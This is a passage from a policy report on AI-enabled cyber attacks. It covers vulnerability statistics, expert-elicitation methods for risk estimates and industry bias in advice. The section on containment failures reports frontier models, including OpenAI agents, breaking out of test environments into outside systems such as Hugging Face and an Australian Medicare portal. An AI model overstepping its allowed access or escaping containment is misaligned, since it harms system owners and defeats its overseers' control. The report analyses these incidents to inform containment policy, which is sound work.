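- cut unnecessary access and connections to the outside
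- install security updates faster
- deal with old systems that no longer get updates
- limit who can get into critical systems, and check their identity properly
- rehearse for a break-in before one happens

The agencies acknowledged that none of this was new. Their advice makes sense whether attackers or defenders gain more, which is probably why agencies from five countries could agree on it.

#### What has happened in the field

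The number of recorded vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026. VulnCheck, a security firm that tracks which flaws attackers use, had counted 100,222 by 13 November, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article on a German trade site. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributed most of the rise to people using AI to search for flaws. The table combines figures from that article and *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), VulnCheck's report on the first half of the year. The table's first row uses another tracker, CVE.ICU, because it counted both years in the same way.

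| Measure | Before | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities recorded | 48,150 in all of 2025 | 97,664 by 14 November |
| Vulnerabilities that attackers newly exploited | About 450 in the second half of 2025 | 495 in the first half |
| Exploited vulnerabilities as a share of those recorded | 2.7% in late 2023 | 1.4% in the first half, and about 1.4% in November |
| Median time from publication to known exploitation | 120 days in 2025 | 80 days in the first half |

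Garrity concluded in July that people had overhyped AI's effect, which he called "real but modest". The number of recorded flaws had risen 45% in six months, but the number exploited had risen only 10%. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI's help, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all flaws. Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, but only 126 had become published vulnerabilities, and attackers had exploited one.

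A steady 1.4% still means many more exploited flaws when the total is much larger. VulnCheck had counted 495 newly exploited flaws for the first half of the year and 1,363 for the year by mid-November. If it counted both figures in the same way, attackers went from exploiting about 80 new flaws a month to about 190. Garrity had warned in July that it was too early to know whether exploitation would catch up with discovery, because it often comes months or years after publication. It may now be starting to catch up, but VulnCheck has also expanded its record-keeping, which could explain part of the increase.

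The US government's list of exploited software flaws, run by CISA, gives less cause for alarm. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reported in July that the number of exploited flaws on the list had not risen that year. Dustin Childs of the security firm Trend Micro said the numbers did not support the "doom and gloom prophets". But the list is far from complete. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws against its decoy computers in the first half of the year, and CISA had listed only 12 of them. An official who relies on the list could easily miss a rise.

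Estimates of how fast attackers move also vary widely. Alexander Leslie of the security firm Recorded Future told Bloomberg, in a story carried by Business Standard, that the average time attackers took to exploit a flaw had fallen from 72 hours to 24. VulnCheck's median was 80 days. Both can be right, because an average for quick attacks differs from the time before VulnCheck learns that attackers have used a flaw. Both figures fell by a third or more, and that shared decline is more useful to an official than either figure alone.

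Much of the rise in discovery has come from software companies checking their own products. Google itself found 401 of the 433 flaws it fixed in one update of its Chrome browser. This helps defenders if customers install the update. It also makes the share of flaws that attackers exploit look smaller, since many of these flaws became public only when a fix was ready.

The people who repair software are struggling to keep up with the flaws being found. *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, sees human capacity as the main constraint. AI can find more flaws than analysts can check, coordinate and fix. In October, curl's maintainers began asking people to report minor flaws in public so that more volunteers could help deal with them. This fits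 the National Academies' explanation of why defenders adapt more slowly.

FIRST told teams that maintain code to expect roughly twice as much work, but thought the load would stay steady for teams that install patches on live systems, because only a small share of flaws needs urgent attention. CISA took a similar approach in a June directive to US federal agencies, which must now consider whether a system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. In the worst cases, agencies have three days to fix the flaw.

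Attackers are using AI to create exploits too. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first time the company had found an attacker with an unknown flaw and an exploit for it that Google believed AI had helped develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google said that finding it early may have prevented that. On 30 September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) went further, concluding that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

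Up to July, defenders seemed to be doing better than the National Academies had expected. The figures since then are more worrying, though they cover only a few months. Neither side can prove its case by counting flaws, because many successful attacks rely on old flaws or weak passwords. Governments would need to count successful break-ins, measure their cost, and compare how long the same organisations take to install a fix with how long attackers take to use the flaw. The incident reports that CISA will receive from infrastructure operators could supply some of this data for the US.

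### Were the containment failures about AI behaviour or poor security?

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into other people's systems. Some experts took this as a sign that developers cannot control what their models do. Others, including Woodward and Rogoyski, blamed the people who had switched off safeguards and failed to isolate the tests.

In October, academics from many countries accepted both explanations in *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). By mid-October it had 420 signatories, including Yoshua Bengio, the cryptographer Dan Boneh of Stanford University and Ron Deibert of the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto. They wrote that the failures were evidence for the importance of alignment, meaning that a model reliably behaves as its developers intend, but that people could also reasonably see the failures as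 an irresponsible lapse in standard security practice. They warned that without immediate changes, future incidents would do far more damage.

The signatories made three recommendations:

1. Organisations that develop, deploy or test models with hacking abilities should immediately adopt containment they can be highly confident in. They should start by airgapping these models, which means disconnecting them from the internet.
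2. Governments and experts should set up an international body to standardise best practice for alignment, and for containment methods that allow models more access than airgapping does. It should also record containment failures.
3. Organisations must report security incidents that involve a containment failure to this body, and the incidents should eventually become public.

Airgapping would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face regardless of how the models behaved, because OpenAI's test did not need the internet. It would not have helped in Australia, where the OpenAI model that got into the Medicare statistics portal needed the internet for its task. The agents in AISI's July test also had internet access by design, so the problem was how they used it.

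Poor containment therefore explains how some models escaped, but not why they tried to. Better isolation would have stopped OpenAI's agents during the test, but customers might later run a model with the same tendencies on the open internet.

There is a good argument for improving containment first. The National Academies point out that today's AI systems come with no clear guarantees about their behaviour, and that even experts cannot always predict it. Meserole told Congress five weeks before the break-in that developers can set firm limits on the environment an agent runs in and the tools it can reach, but that failures in the model itself are hard to predict. A company can disconnect a test server today, but nobody knows how long it will take to make models reliably stay within their instructions.

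Companies are likely to resist airgapping the models they sell, because many customers pay for agents that can use the web. The signatories seem to have expected this, since they call airgapping a starting point and want the new body to develop alternatives. That body could take years to set up, so the signatories' reporting rule would be more useful in the short term if national governments adopted it first.

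Researchers could measure how much of the problem comes from the models' behaviour by rerunning the tests in sealed copies of the original environments. They would tell some models clearly not to leave, give others the original instructions, and count how often each group tries to leave. If clear instructions stop nearly all the attempts, companies can fix most of the problem by managing their tests better. If many models still try, developers have to change how they train models, and stronger containment will only hide the problem until release.

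### Which disagreements can evidence settle?

Officials can settle factual disputes by funding the right tests. They do not yet know how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws on a fixed budget, how much a scaffold adds to a frontier model, or how often models try to leave a test when told not to. AISI or CAISI could probably answer all three questions within months if they had access to the models. Until then, an official who hears two experts contradict each other should ask what each measured. Epoch AI and Meserole, for example, would have given compatible answers about finding flaws.

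Tests cannot settle disputes about forecasts, because nobody can measure today whether defenders will have the advantage in 2028. Officials can instead ask forecasters for a number and a date, write them down and check them later. In June, FIRST forecast about 66,000 recorded vulnerabilities for the whole of 2026, but by mid-November the total was already about 50% higher. The forecast was badly wrong but useful, because officials can now see that FIRST underestimated the effect of AI and allow for that next time. They cannot do the same with the Five Eyes agencies' warning, because the agencies did not say what would have to happen, or by when, to prove it wrong.

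Experts can also agree on the facts and forecasts and still disagree about what to do. Two experts might both accept that restricting a model gives defenders three extra months, but disagree about whether that is worth cutting off allied governments and paying customers. Publicizing containment failures would help other companies avoid them, but it could also embarrass the victims or help an attacker. Experts can estimate these drawbacks, but ministers have to decide which ones to accept, and they should not delay that decision in the hope that more evidence will settle it.

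Experts do not always separate the three kinds of claim. Garrity's description "overhyped" combines a fact about the first half of 2026 with a view about how much attention the subject deserves. IAPS's call for "urgent action" combines a forecast with a policy recommendation. An official could accept every figure Garrity published in July and still follow IAPS's advice, because AI could make attacks much worse before the exploitation figures show it.

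## How can expert judgements be turned into estimates of risk?

When experts disagree about a threat, officials can ask each for a numerical estimate and combine the answers by a fixed procedure. Regulators have long used this kind of expert elicitation for accidents too rare to estimate from past cases. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) cites a 1990 US assessment of five nuclear power plants, in which several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years. The best-known procedure is the Delphi method, which the American research institute RAND developed in the 1950s. In this method, experts answer privately, read each other's reasons without knowing who wrote them, and then answer again.

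### How a panel works

1. Define a question with a measurable answer. Nobody can check an answer to "How dangerous is AI hacking?", but "How many hospitals will report a ransomware attack in 2027?" will have one. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) Small changes in wording can change the answers, so Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, tried out their questions on a small group twice before the main survey.
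2. Choose people who know different things, such as network defenders, AI testers and analysts who track criminal groups, and give them all the same briefing.
3. Collect private estimates with ranges. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a format meant to reduce overconfidence. Each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a percentage for how confident they are that the truth lies within the range.
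4. Share the reasons anonymously, so that nobody defers to the most senior person.
5. Ask everyone again. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, point out that some disagreement comes only from people reading a definition differently, and a second round can remove it.
6. Combine the final estimates.
7. Score them once the real outcome is known.

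A panel typically takes three to four months to complete three rounds. By AISI's estimates, the length of the cyber tasks that AI models can complete nearly doubles in that time, so the panel's answers may describe the previous generation of models by the time a minister reads them.

### An invented example

Suppose a health ministry wants to estimate a year's losses from one type of ransomware attack on clinics. All the numbers here are invented. The ministry multiplies four factors:

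yearly loss = attackers × attempts each × chance of success × loss per success

It assumes 200 attackers and a loss of £0.5 million per successful attack, and asks a panel how AI would change the other two factors.

| Invented scenario | Attempts each | Chance of success | Successful attacks | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 5 | 4% | 40 | £20 million |
| With AI, middle view | 10 | 6% | 120 | £60 million |
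| With AI, highest views | 25 | 12% | 600 | £300 million |

In the middle view, attempts double and the chance of success rises by half, which triples the loss. Errors also multiply, so if the panel overestimated each of the four factors by 50%, the total would be about five times too high.

The chance that an attack succeeds can itself be calculated by multiplying the success rates of its steps. An attack with three necessary steps, which attackers complete 50%, 40% and 20% of the time, succeeds 4% of the time. If AI raised those rates to 57%, 46% and 23%, the attack would succeed 6% of the time. For the multiplication to be valid, experts have to estimate the chance of completing each step on the assumption that the attacker has completed the earlier ones, which is easy to forget.

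The £300 million may also be higher than anyone on the panel believes, if one expert suggested 25 attempts and another suggested 12%. The ministry should calculate a total for each expert before combining their estimates. Suppose one expert thinks AI will change nothing (£20 million) and another gives both of the highest estimates (£300 million). The average of their totals is £160 million. Averaging their inputs first would give 15 attempts and 8%, and a total of only £120 million.

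### Mean, median or geometric mean?

Now suppose five experts estimate the chance of success without AI as 1%, 2%, 2%, 5% and 40%. The ministry could combine these in three ways, and each gives a different yearly loss:

| Method | Combined estimate | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (add them up and divide by five) | 10% | £50 million |
| Median (the middle answer) | 2% | £10 million |
| Geometric mean (multiply them and take the fifth root) | about 3.8% | about £19 million |

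The mean is the right figure to use if the ministry wants an expected loss and thinks each expert is equally likely to be correct. One expert's estimate accounts for eight of the mean's ten percentage points, which is reasonable if that expert may have seen something the others have not.

The median is safer if the 40% might come from a misread question. But it would still be 2% if the fifth expert had said 90%, so it can hide a warning.

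The geometric mean suits quantities on which experts' estimates differ by multiples, such as the number of attackers, because it treats a doubling from 1% to 2% the same as a doubling from 20% to 40%. It's always below the arithmetic mean when the experts disagree, so it tends to understate an expected loss, and a single estimate of zero makes the result zero.

Published studies combine experts' estimates in different ways. Saeri and colleagues report means, and Halstead and Righetti report medians, so officials can't compare their headline numbers directly. Lorenz and Fritz use the mean for single values and the median for lopsided distributions. I think any panel's report should include the individual answers, and somebody should ask any expert whose answer is far from the others to explain it.

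### What have panels said about AI-enabled attacks?

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt so far. Most of the core team works at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. The paper presents nine models of different attacks, from amateur phishing to state espionage, using the same four factors as the invented example.

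Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one of the nine, a ransomware attack on a small company. The team approached 43 cyber security experts, and nine agreed to take part. In each of two rounds, each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, with a range and reasons for each of the 50 estimates. Between rounds, they discussed their answers in an online workshop run by superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

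The experts agreed far more about probabilities than about the number of attackers, the number of attempts or the size of the losses. Their estimates of those quantities also diverged more as the hypothetical AI became more capable. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same answer at every level of capability.

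Seven of the nine risk models showed higher losses with the best AI systems of October 2025 than without AI. The other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, showed lower losses, which is partly an artefact of using AI models in place of experts in those scenarios. The AI models' ranges were often much narrower than the baseline ranges, which cut out some of the rare, very expensive outcomes. Murray and colleagues advised against using the exact numbers for decisions.

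They had also modelled a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in two hacking benchmarks. Four months later, Mythos Preview solved every task in one of them, CyBench.

#### The worm survey

Halstead and Righetti, of the research organisation GovAI, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to study a narrower danger: worms, which are malware that spreads between computers by itself. They estimate that the two worst worms of recent years, WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage respectively.

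The researchers invited 33 people and paid participants about $700 each. Eight cyber security experts and 13 superforecasters answered in July and August 2025. All 13 superforecasters answered again in a second wave that winter, but only four experts did. Participants estimated the risk in 2026 with no further AI progress, and then with a specific new AI ability. The second scenario assumed that a study had found that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write the most powerful kind of exploit within three months, and that the model was open-weight with no safeguards.

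| Median estimate for 2026 | No further AI progress | With the new ability |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing $10 billion or more: experts | about 12% | 41% |
| Chance of a worm causing $10 billion or more: superforecasters | about 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms: experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| Expected damage from all such worms: superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

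Halstead and Righetti did not believe all of these numbers. Worms had caused roughly $1 billion of damage a year since 2009, so even the estimates without AI progress were about ten times the historical rate. They gave more weight to their other methods, including a model that multiplied attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the likely damage. Using that model, they estimated the extra damage from the first major worm at roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

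The ratio between the two scenarios varied less. AI raised the estimated risk three- to fivefold on both direct questions, so telling a minister that AI "at least triples" the risk is safer than quoting "$67 billion".

The same people forecast the new ability too late. The median expert expected it in 2031 or 2032 (the report gives both years), and the median superforecaster in 2029 or 2030. Halstead and Righetti now call these forecasts conservative. They do not think AI has reached the bar yet, but find it hard to rule out that a model like Mythos would reach it if someone released the weights without safeguards.

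Survey respondents also assessed two policies, safeguards and a four-month head start for defenders. The median respondent in each group thought that either would reduce the risk compared with immediate open release. Respondents disagreed widely about by how much, and several doubted that four months was long enough.

#### A much larger panel

In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study in which 272 AI experts rated 24 risks, including one category for weapons and cyber attacks. Even with practical countermeasures, the experts put the chance of that category causing a catastrophe within five years above 10%. Catastrophes included outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

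This helps a government compare cyber attacks and weapons with other AI risks, but it is little help in judging hacking alone, because the category also includes biological weapons. The ratings are also hard to believe when combined. Without new countermeasures, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be at least 85%. The risks overlap, so the implied chance is lower, but experts who rate risks one at a time may not notice the combined chance their answers imply.

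### Can AI models replace the experts?

Murray and colleagues used AI for the other eight scenarios because human panels were too slow and expensive. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented people with different professional backgrounds. On the ransomware scenario, where they could compare the AI with a human panel, its probabilities were within 6% of the panel's on average. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the panel predicted a much larger rise in total losses, in some cases more than ten times the AI's.

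Lorenz and Fritz tested the idea more thoroughly. They hid one AI system's score on a hacking benchmark and asked an AI panel to predict it from the other systems' scores. The two leading models were typically off by about five percentage points, whereas guessing the average would have been off by 12 to 20. But across all the models they tested, the panellists' predicted ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Predicting a test score from similar scores is also much easier than predicting what criminals will do.

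They then compared AI panels with human ones. In an earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), two human panels had estimated how likely an attacker with AI help was to succeed in developing malware, and their estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. A panel run on GPT-5.1 was only five points from the first human panel. That is encouraging for the AI, but the gap between the human panels also shows how much a result can depend on who is on the panel.

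Agreement among AI panellists means little if they are all the same model. When Lorenz and Fritz gave one model different professional backgrounds, its answers differed by 2.4 points at first and by only 0.5 after the panellists had seen each other's reasons. Different models with the same background still differed by 4.4 points. An official who hears that five AI experts agree should therefore ask whether they were different models.

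AI panels are probably most useful for preparing and updating human panels. In one ransomware question, the briefing gave both the share of victims who pay and the average payment by those who do. The question asked only for the average payment, but four of the five AI panellists in each panel multiplied the two figures. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake in the panellists' written reasoning and reworded the question, after which GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. A ministry could catch ambiguities like this in an afternoon, before it pays any human experts. It could also rerun the AI panel whenever a new model comes out.

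### How far can officials trust the numbers?

Experts are often overconfident, and their ranges are a good place to look for it. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts who were far from the group's average also gave wider ranges, as they should if they took their colleagues' views seriously. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the nine experts ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. Some of them were alone in their view and still very sure of it. (The group could also be wrong, so this doesn't measure accuracy.)

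Training improves forecasts somewhat. A well-calibrated forecaster's 10% forecasts come true about one time in ten. Researchers often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. A 10% forecast scores 0.01 if the event does not happen and 0.81 if it does. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in a four-year series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments, and that practice also helped.

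Those forecasters learned the answers to their questions fairly soon, but forecasters of rare disasters may wait decades. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a huge worm attack at 1%, another puts it at 5%, and the second is exactly right. There is still a 60% chance that ten years pass without an attack, in which case the first expert will score better.

Sometimes nobody can score a forecast. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that no public source has complete data on AI-enabled attacks against large financial firms. Participants in the worm survey answered questions about a hypothetical study that never took place, so they had no prospect of feedback.

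Officials can partly get around this by adding questions that will have answers within months, such as how many exploited flaws CISA will list by June, and giving more weight to the experts who do well. The weighting may not change the estimates much. Lorenz and Fritz reproduced a 2019 study of melting ice sheets by Bamber and colleagues, who had weighted experts by their performance on test questions. For 2050 under high warming, the weighted estimate was close to the unweighted one. Experts who are good at predicting the number of exploited flaws may also be no better than others at estimating losses.

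#### Too few experts, and too little data

Few people know both AI and network defence, which is one reason why Murray and colleagues had nine participants and Halstead and Righetti had four experts in their second wave. Some of the worm survey's experts had also commented on drafts of the report. The researchers overlap too, since Mario Fritz worked on both the SaferAI models and the test of AI panels. A government that commissions a new panel may end up asking many of the same people.

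Most of these people cannot see classified evidence. Murray and colleagues had little data on failed attacks, the number of attackers or how often they try, because attackers publish little and victims often keep quiet. Intelligence agencies know more about this. A government could put the same questions to a panel with security clearance and a panel without it. If the answers were similar, ministers could rely on the public panel and publish its reasoning. If the answers were far apart, ministers would know the public debate was missing something important.

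#### Weaknesses in the models

Even good expert estimates can produce a misleading risk estimate if the model that combines them is flawed. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, criticises most models for treating their inputs as independent, when an AI that is good at one part of an attack is probably good at others. Checking how each pair of inputs is related soon becomes impractical, since five inputs form ten pairs and ten inputs form 45. Adding detail can therefore make a model look more accurate than it is.

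The SaferAI models leave out how defenders would respond, which makes their loss estimates too high. But any set of scenarios misses some kinds of attack, so the total across all the scenarios may be too low. The comparison with a world without AI will also get harder, because there may soon be few attackers who don't use AI.

Jackson and colleagues recommend running several simple models with different assumptions. Two models may give different estimates of the total loss but still rank countermeasures in the same order, which is often all an official needs.

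The health ministry in the invented example might be considering a £10 million programme that halves attackers' chance of success. The programme would save £30 million a year under the middle view and £150 million under the highest, so the ministry could go ahead without settling which is right. If it cost £50 million, the decision would depend on which view is right, and the ministry should ask the panel again about the number of attempts, where the experts disagree most.

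## What biases and gaps does the advice carry?

Nearly everyone who can advise a minister on AI and hacking, including most potential members of an expert panel, has an employer, customer or funder with a stake in the answer. Their advice may still be right, but knowing their interests helps an official decide what to check. There is now enough evidence to check several of the common complaints about such advice.

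### Do AI companies exaggerate the danger?

Woodward and Rogoyski write that AI companies mix announcements of small improvements with others that might count as "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt", the computer industry's old name for marketing that works by frightening people. They attribute this to financial pressure. Training costs are enormous, few other industries would tolerate the companies' ratio of debt to income, and nothing technical stops one company from overtaking another, so each has to keep looking like the leader. A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling investors that the model is very good. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and raised $65 billion in May.

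The timing would look the same if Anthropic had told the truth, so the charge depends on what testers found. Woodward and Rogoyski don't name a warning that turned out to be false. Anthropic had claimed a leap in two skills, finding flaws and writing exploits, and tests by Epoch AI and AISI supported its warning about exploits. The claim about finding flaws has held up less well. Epoch AI could not confirm a jump, and very few of Anthropic's more than 23,000 findings had become published vulnerabilities by July, though some of the rest were probably waiting for someone to check or fix them. Still, officials could learn more from the total about how hard people were searching than about how much danger they faced.

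The alarm also hurt Anthropic. It kept its best model off general sale, and officials' worry about Mythos probably contributed to the export order that cut customers off from its newest models for almost three weeks.

Sceptics also have to use the companies' data. To show that models are still improving, Woodward and Rogoyski cite Anthropic's report that its model found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. They acknowledge that much of the evidence on AI-run attacks comes from one company describing the misuse of its own product.

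Officials can at least quote such numbers carefully. In a letter to MPs on 9 July, Bailey (2026), the governor of the Bank of England, wrote that Anthropic "claimed" to have found 23,019 "candidate" vulnerabilities in open-source software. He added that success in a simulation does not by itself show that a model could reliably attack a well-defended target.

### Who gains from reassurance?

Companies can also profit from calm, because calm leaves them free to release models. In July 2026, after reports that the US government might restrict Chinese open-weight models, companies lobbied on both sides within days. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the sequence:

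- 22 July: the Little Tech Association writes to the president's science adviser and the commerce secretary for 179 founders and member companies. It argues that safeguards should depend on what a model can do, who uses it and how, and not on whether the developer publishes the weights.
- 23 July: AISI and CAISI publish their test of Kimi K3.
- 24 July: Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Mozilla, Hugging Face and others argue in a joint statement that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models. They say that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

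OpenAI and Anthropic, whose best models are closed, were making the opposite case in Washington that week. Both camps talked about security, and both had a business reason for their position. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, Hugging Face hosts those models, and OpenAI and Anthropic lose customers to them.

The government test was more useful than any guess about motives. Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks, which was a problem for supporters of open-weight models. It had also produced none of the most serious exploits, which counted against the claim that Chinese models had caught up. The test could not settle whether ministers should restrict the model, but it gave them reason to stop repeating claims that the results contradicted.

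Silence can reassure as well, and the companies' late disclosures of their testing accidents left governments calmer than they should have been.

### Firms that sell defences

Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) found in *A Mythos moment?*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, that shares in several cyber security firms fell sharply when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Many people took this to mean that investors expected AI to make the firms' products obsolete. The economists found the fall notable because greater cyber risk might be expected to raise demand for protection.

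Security vendors had good reason to tell customers that AI attacks require more of the products and services vendors sell. The day after Kendall and Jarvis wrote to business leaders, IT Security Guru (2026) quoted Muhammad Yahya Patel, an adviser at the security firm Huntress, calling their letter "an alarm bell". Kiteworks, another security company, put AISI's doubling time in the headline of an article on its own site, *AI Attack Autonomy Doubles Every 4.7 Months*.

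A firm's commercial interest doesn't determine what it says, though. VulnCheck makes its money by tracking the flaws that attackers use, yet its July report described AI's effect as "real but modest". VulnCheck published both the number of exploited flaws and the total they came from, so readers could calculate the 1.4% themselves. Officials could ask any vendor for both numbers before repeating its warning. They would lose some striking quotations, and warnings from some small firms that see real attacks but keep no totals.

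### Have the companies captured policy?

Regulatory capture, the bending of public policy towards the interests of the industry it concerns, is a more serious charge than exaggeration. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, is the study most often associated with capture in AI policy and draws on interviews with 17 experts on AI policy in the US. The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that put too much weight on some goals. The table shows the routes of influence they raised most often.

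| Route | Roughly what it involves | Interviews that raised it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and other direct argument | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers and what they study | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what officials get to know | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Gaining deference through prestige | 7 |
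| Media capture | Shaping news coverage | 7 |

These are counts of opinions, so they don't measure whether any route worked. Events since then give some evidence on most of them.

Companies control a lot of what officials know, but officials often ask for the information. According to the law firm CMS (2026), Anthropic agreed, at Bailey's request, to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, on weaknesses that Mythos had found in the financial system's defences. It's hard to object to that meeting, since the regulators needed to know and no university could have told them, but they still heard one company's account of its own model.

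Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, gave a clearer example of agenda-setting in June 2026. Citing briefings and hearings with industry leaders, he said that China was months or even weeks away from matching American frontier AI, CyberScoop reported. He concluded that federal agencies and infrastructure operators needed support to use advanced American models. Both the warning and the remedy suited American AI companies very well. When AISI and CAISI tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 a month later, it was roughly five months behind on a cyber range and further behind at writing exploits, which supports Garbarino's estimate of months but not weeks.

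Companies influence academics mostly through money and equipment. According to the Paris Peace Forum, industry produced 87 of the AI models that experts counted as notable in 2025, and academia produced one. Researchers who want to study the newest models therefore depend on the companies that make them. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund is one of the few funds that support work on AI and hacking, with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several charitable donors. A researcher who takes that money can still criticise the companies, but has to consider whether doing so will affect the next grant.

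Charitable money isn't neutral either. The Paris Peace Forum says AI safety research grew after 2016 largely because of one foundation, whose preferences shaped fellowships, grants and new organisations all at once. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, the field also lost a fund that had committed about $30 million to AI safety projects in nine months.

People also move between government and industry. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, both Silicon Valley figures, were key architects of President Trump's AI agenda. By June 2026 Sacks had moved to PCAST and Krishnan was about to leave, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Rogoyski, who made the marketing charge with Woodward, wrote the first UK cyber export strategy while on secondment to the Cabinet Office and has held senior posts at the security companies CGI and Roke Manor Research. A government that refused to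 hire such people would have far fewer who understood the subject.

One argument against the claim that AI companies have captured the US government is that it has treated at least one of them very roughly. In June it gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw its best models. But the order followed a call from the chief executive of Amazon, and Axios described companies having to deal with personalities and politics as much as policy. A few executives seem to have unusually good access to the government, but they don't all want the same thing, and this doesn't look like an industry running the government. The 2024 interviewees feared that developers would face no binding federal rules, which is what happened, but Trump opposed such rules from the start, so the companies may have been pushing for something he already wanted.

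Official records don't show the public what companies told officials. British departments list ministers' meetings with outside organisations, usually with a few words on the subject, and American lobbying reports show spending and topics. Officials could keep a short note of every company claim that contributes to a decision and what the company stood to gain, and publish it after about six months. Some companies would then say less, especially about their rivals.

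### One growth rate in many documents

By the summer of 2026, anyone who read official papers on AI and hacking would have met the same alarming growth rate again and again. The number had one main origin:

- December 2025: in the summary of the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its staff write that performance "in some areas" is doubling every eight months.
- February 2026: AISI's staff estimate internally that the length of cyber tasks models can complete is doubling every 4.7 months.
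- 15 April: Kendall and Jarvis tell business leaders that "frontier model capabilities" are doubling every four months.
- Soon afterwards: the trade association techUK repeats the ministers' sentence almost word for word, but credits it to AISI's "latest report".
- May: AISI publishes the 4.7-month estimate with its method and caveats. Kiteworks later tells its readers that AISI had measured full, multi-stage attacks. AISI had in fact used short, self-contained tasks, and it keeps its cyber ranges out of the calculation.
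- July: the Paris Peace Forum attributes the 4.7 months to "national AI safety and security institutes", in the plural. Its only source is AISI's post from May.
- July: in an EU action plan published by the Council of the EU, a footnote cites AISI's research, limits it to controlled tests, and says only that the length is doubling "over months rather than years".

The EU's officials handled the claim best, by leaving out a precise figure they didn't need. The others each changed the claim, and none of the changes weakened it. Kendall and Jarvis also told businesses that AISI gave the government an "independently verified" assessment. AISI is independent of Anthropic, but it is part of Kendall's department, and nobody outside could check the calculation until May.

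Agreement among such documents is much weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a measurement is badly off. If five reports each made an independent measurement, the chance that all five are badly off would be 0.2^5, or about 0.03%, but if all five copied one measurement, it would still be 20%.

Financial authorities drew on the same few tests. Aldasoro and colleagues compared models using AISI's results and Anthropic's own paper on Mythos Preview. They wrote that GPT-5.5 "performed even better" on expert tasks, with 71.4% against 68.6%, but a single task in AISI's suite can change a score by more than that. Bailey cited AISI for the step change in GPT-5.5 and Anthropic for the number of flaws.

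Copying can also add new errors. BIS economists estimated that a full attack on the scale of AISI's range would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview, about a fifth of that with models such as Claude Opus 4.8, and as little as $50 to $100 with the cheapest models. AISI's own figures for a full attempt were $85 with the slightly older Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with a DeepSeek model. The estimates may differ because they treat discounts for repeated text differently. An official asking whether a small criminal gang could afford such an attack would get very different answers from two respectable public bodies writing about the same test.

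In a separate study, Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested models with the help of ten security professionals and found that the models' offensive cyber capability had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. At that rate capability grows about 4.3 times in a year, against eight times at the ministers' rate. This supports the view that growth is fast, but not the ministers' figure. Lyptus borrowed its method from METR, whose software results AISI had used as a cross-check. If the time a human needs is a poor guide to how hard a task is for a model, the Lyptus, METR and AISI results are all wrong in the same way. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly.

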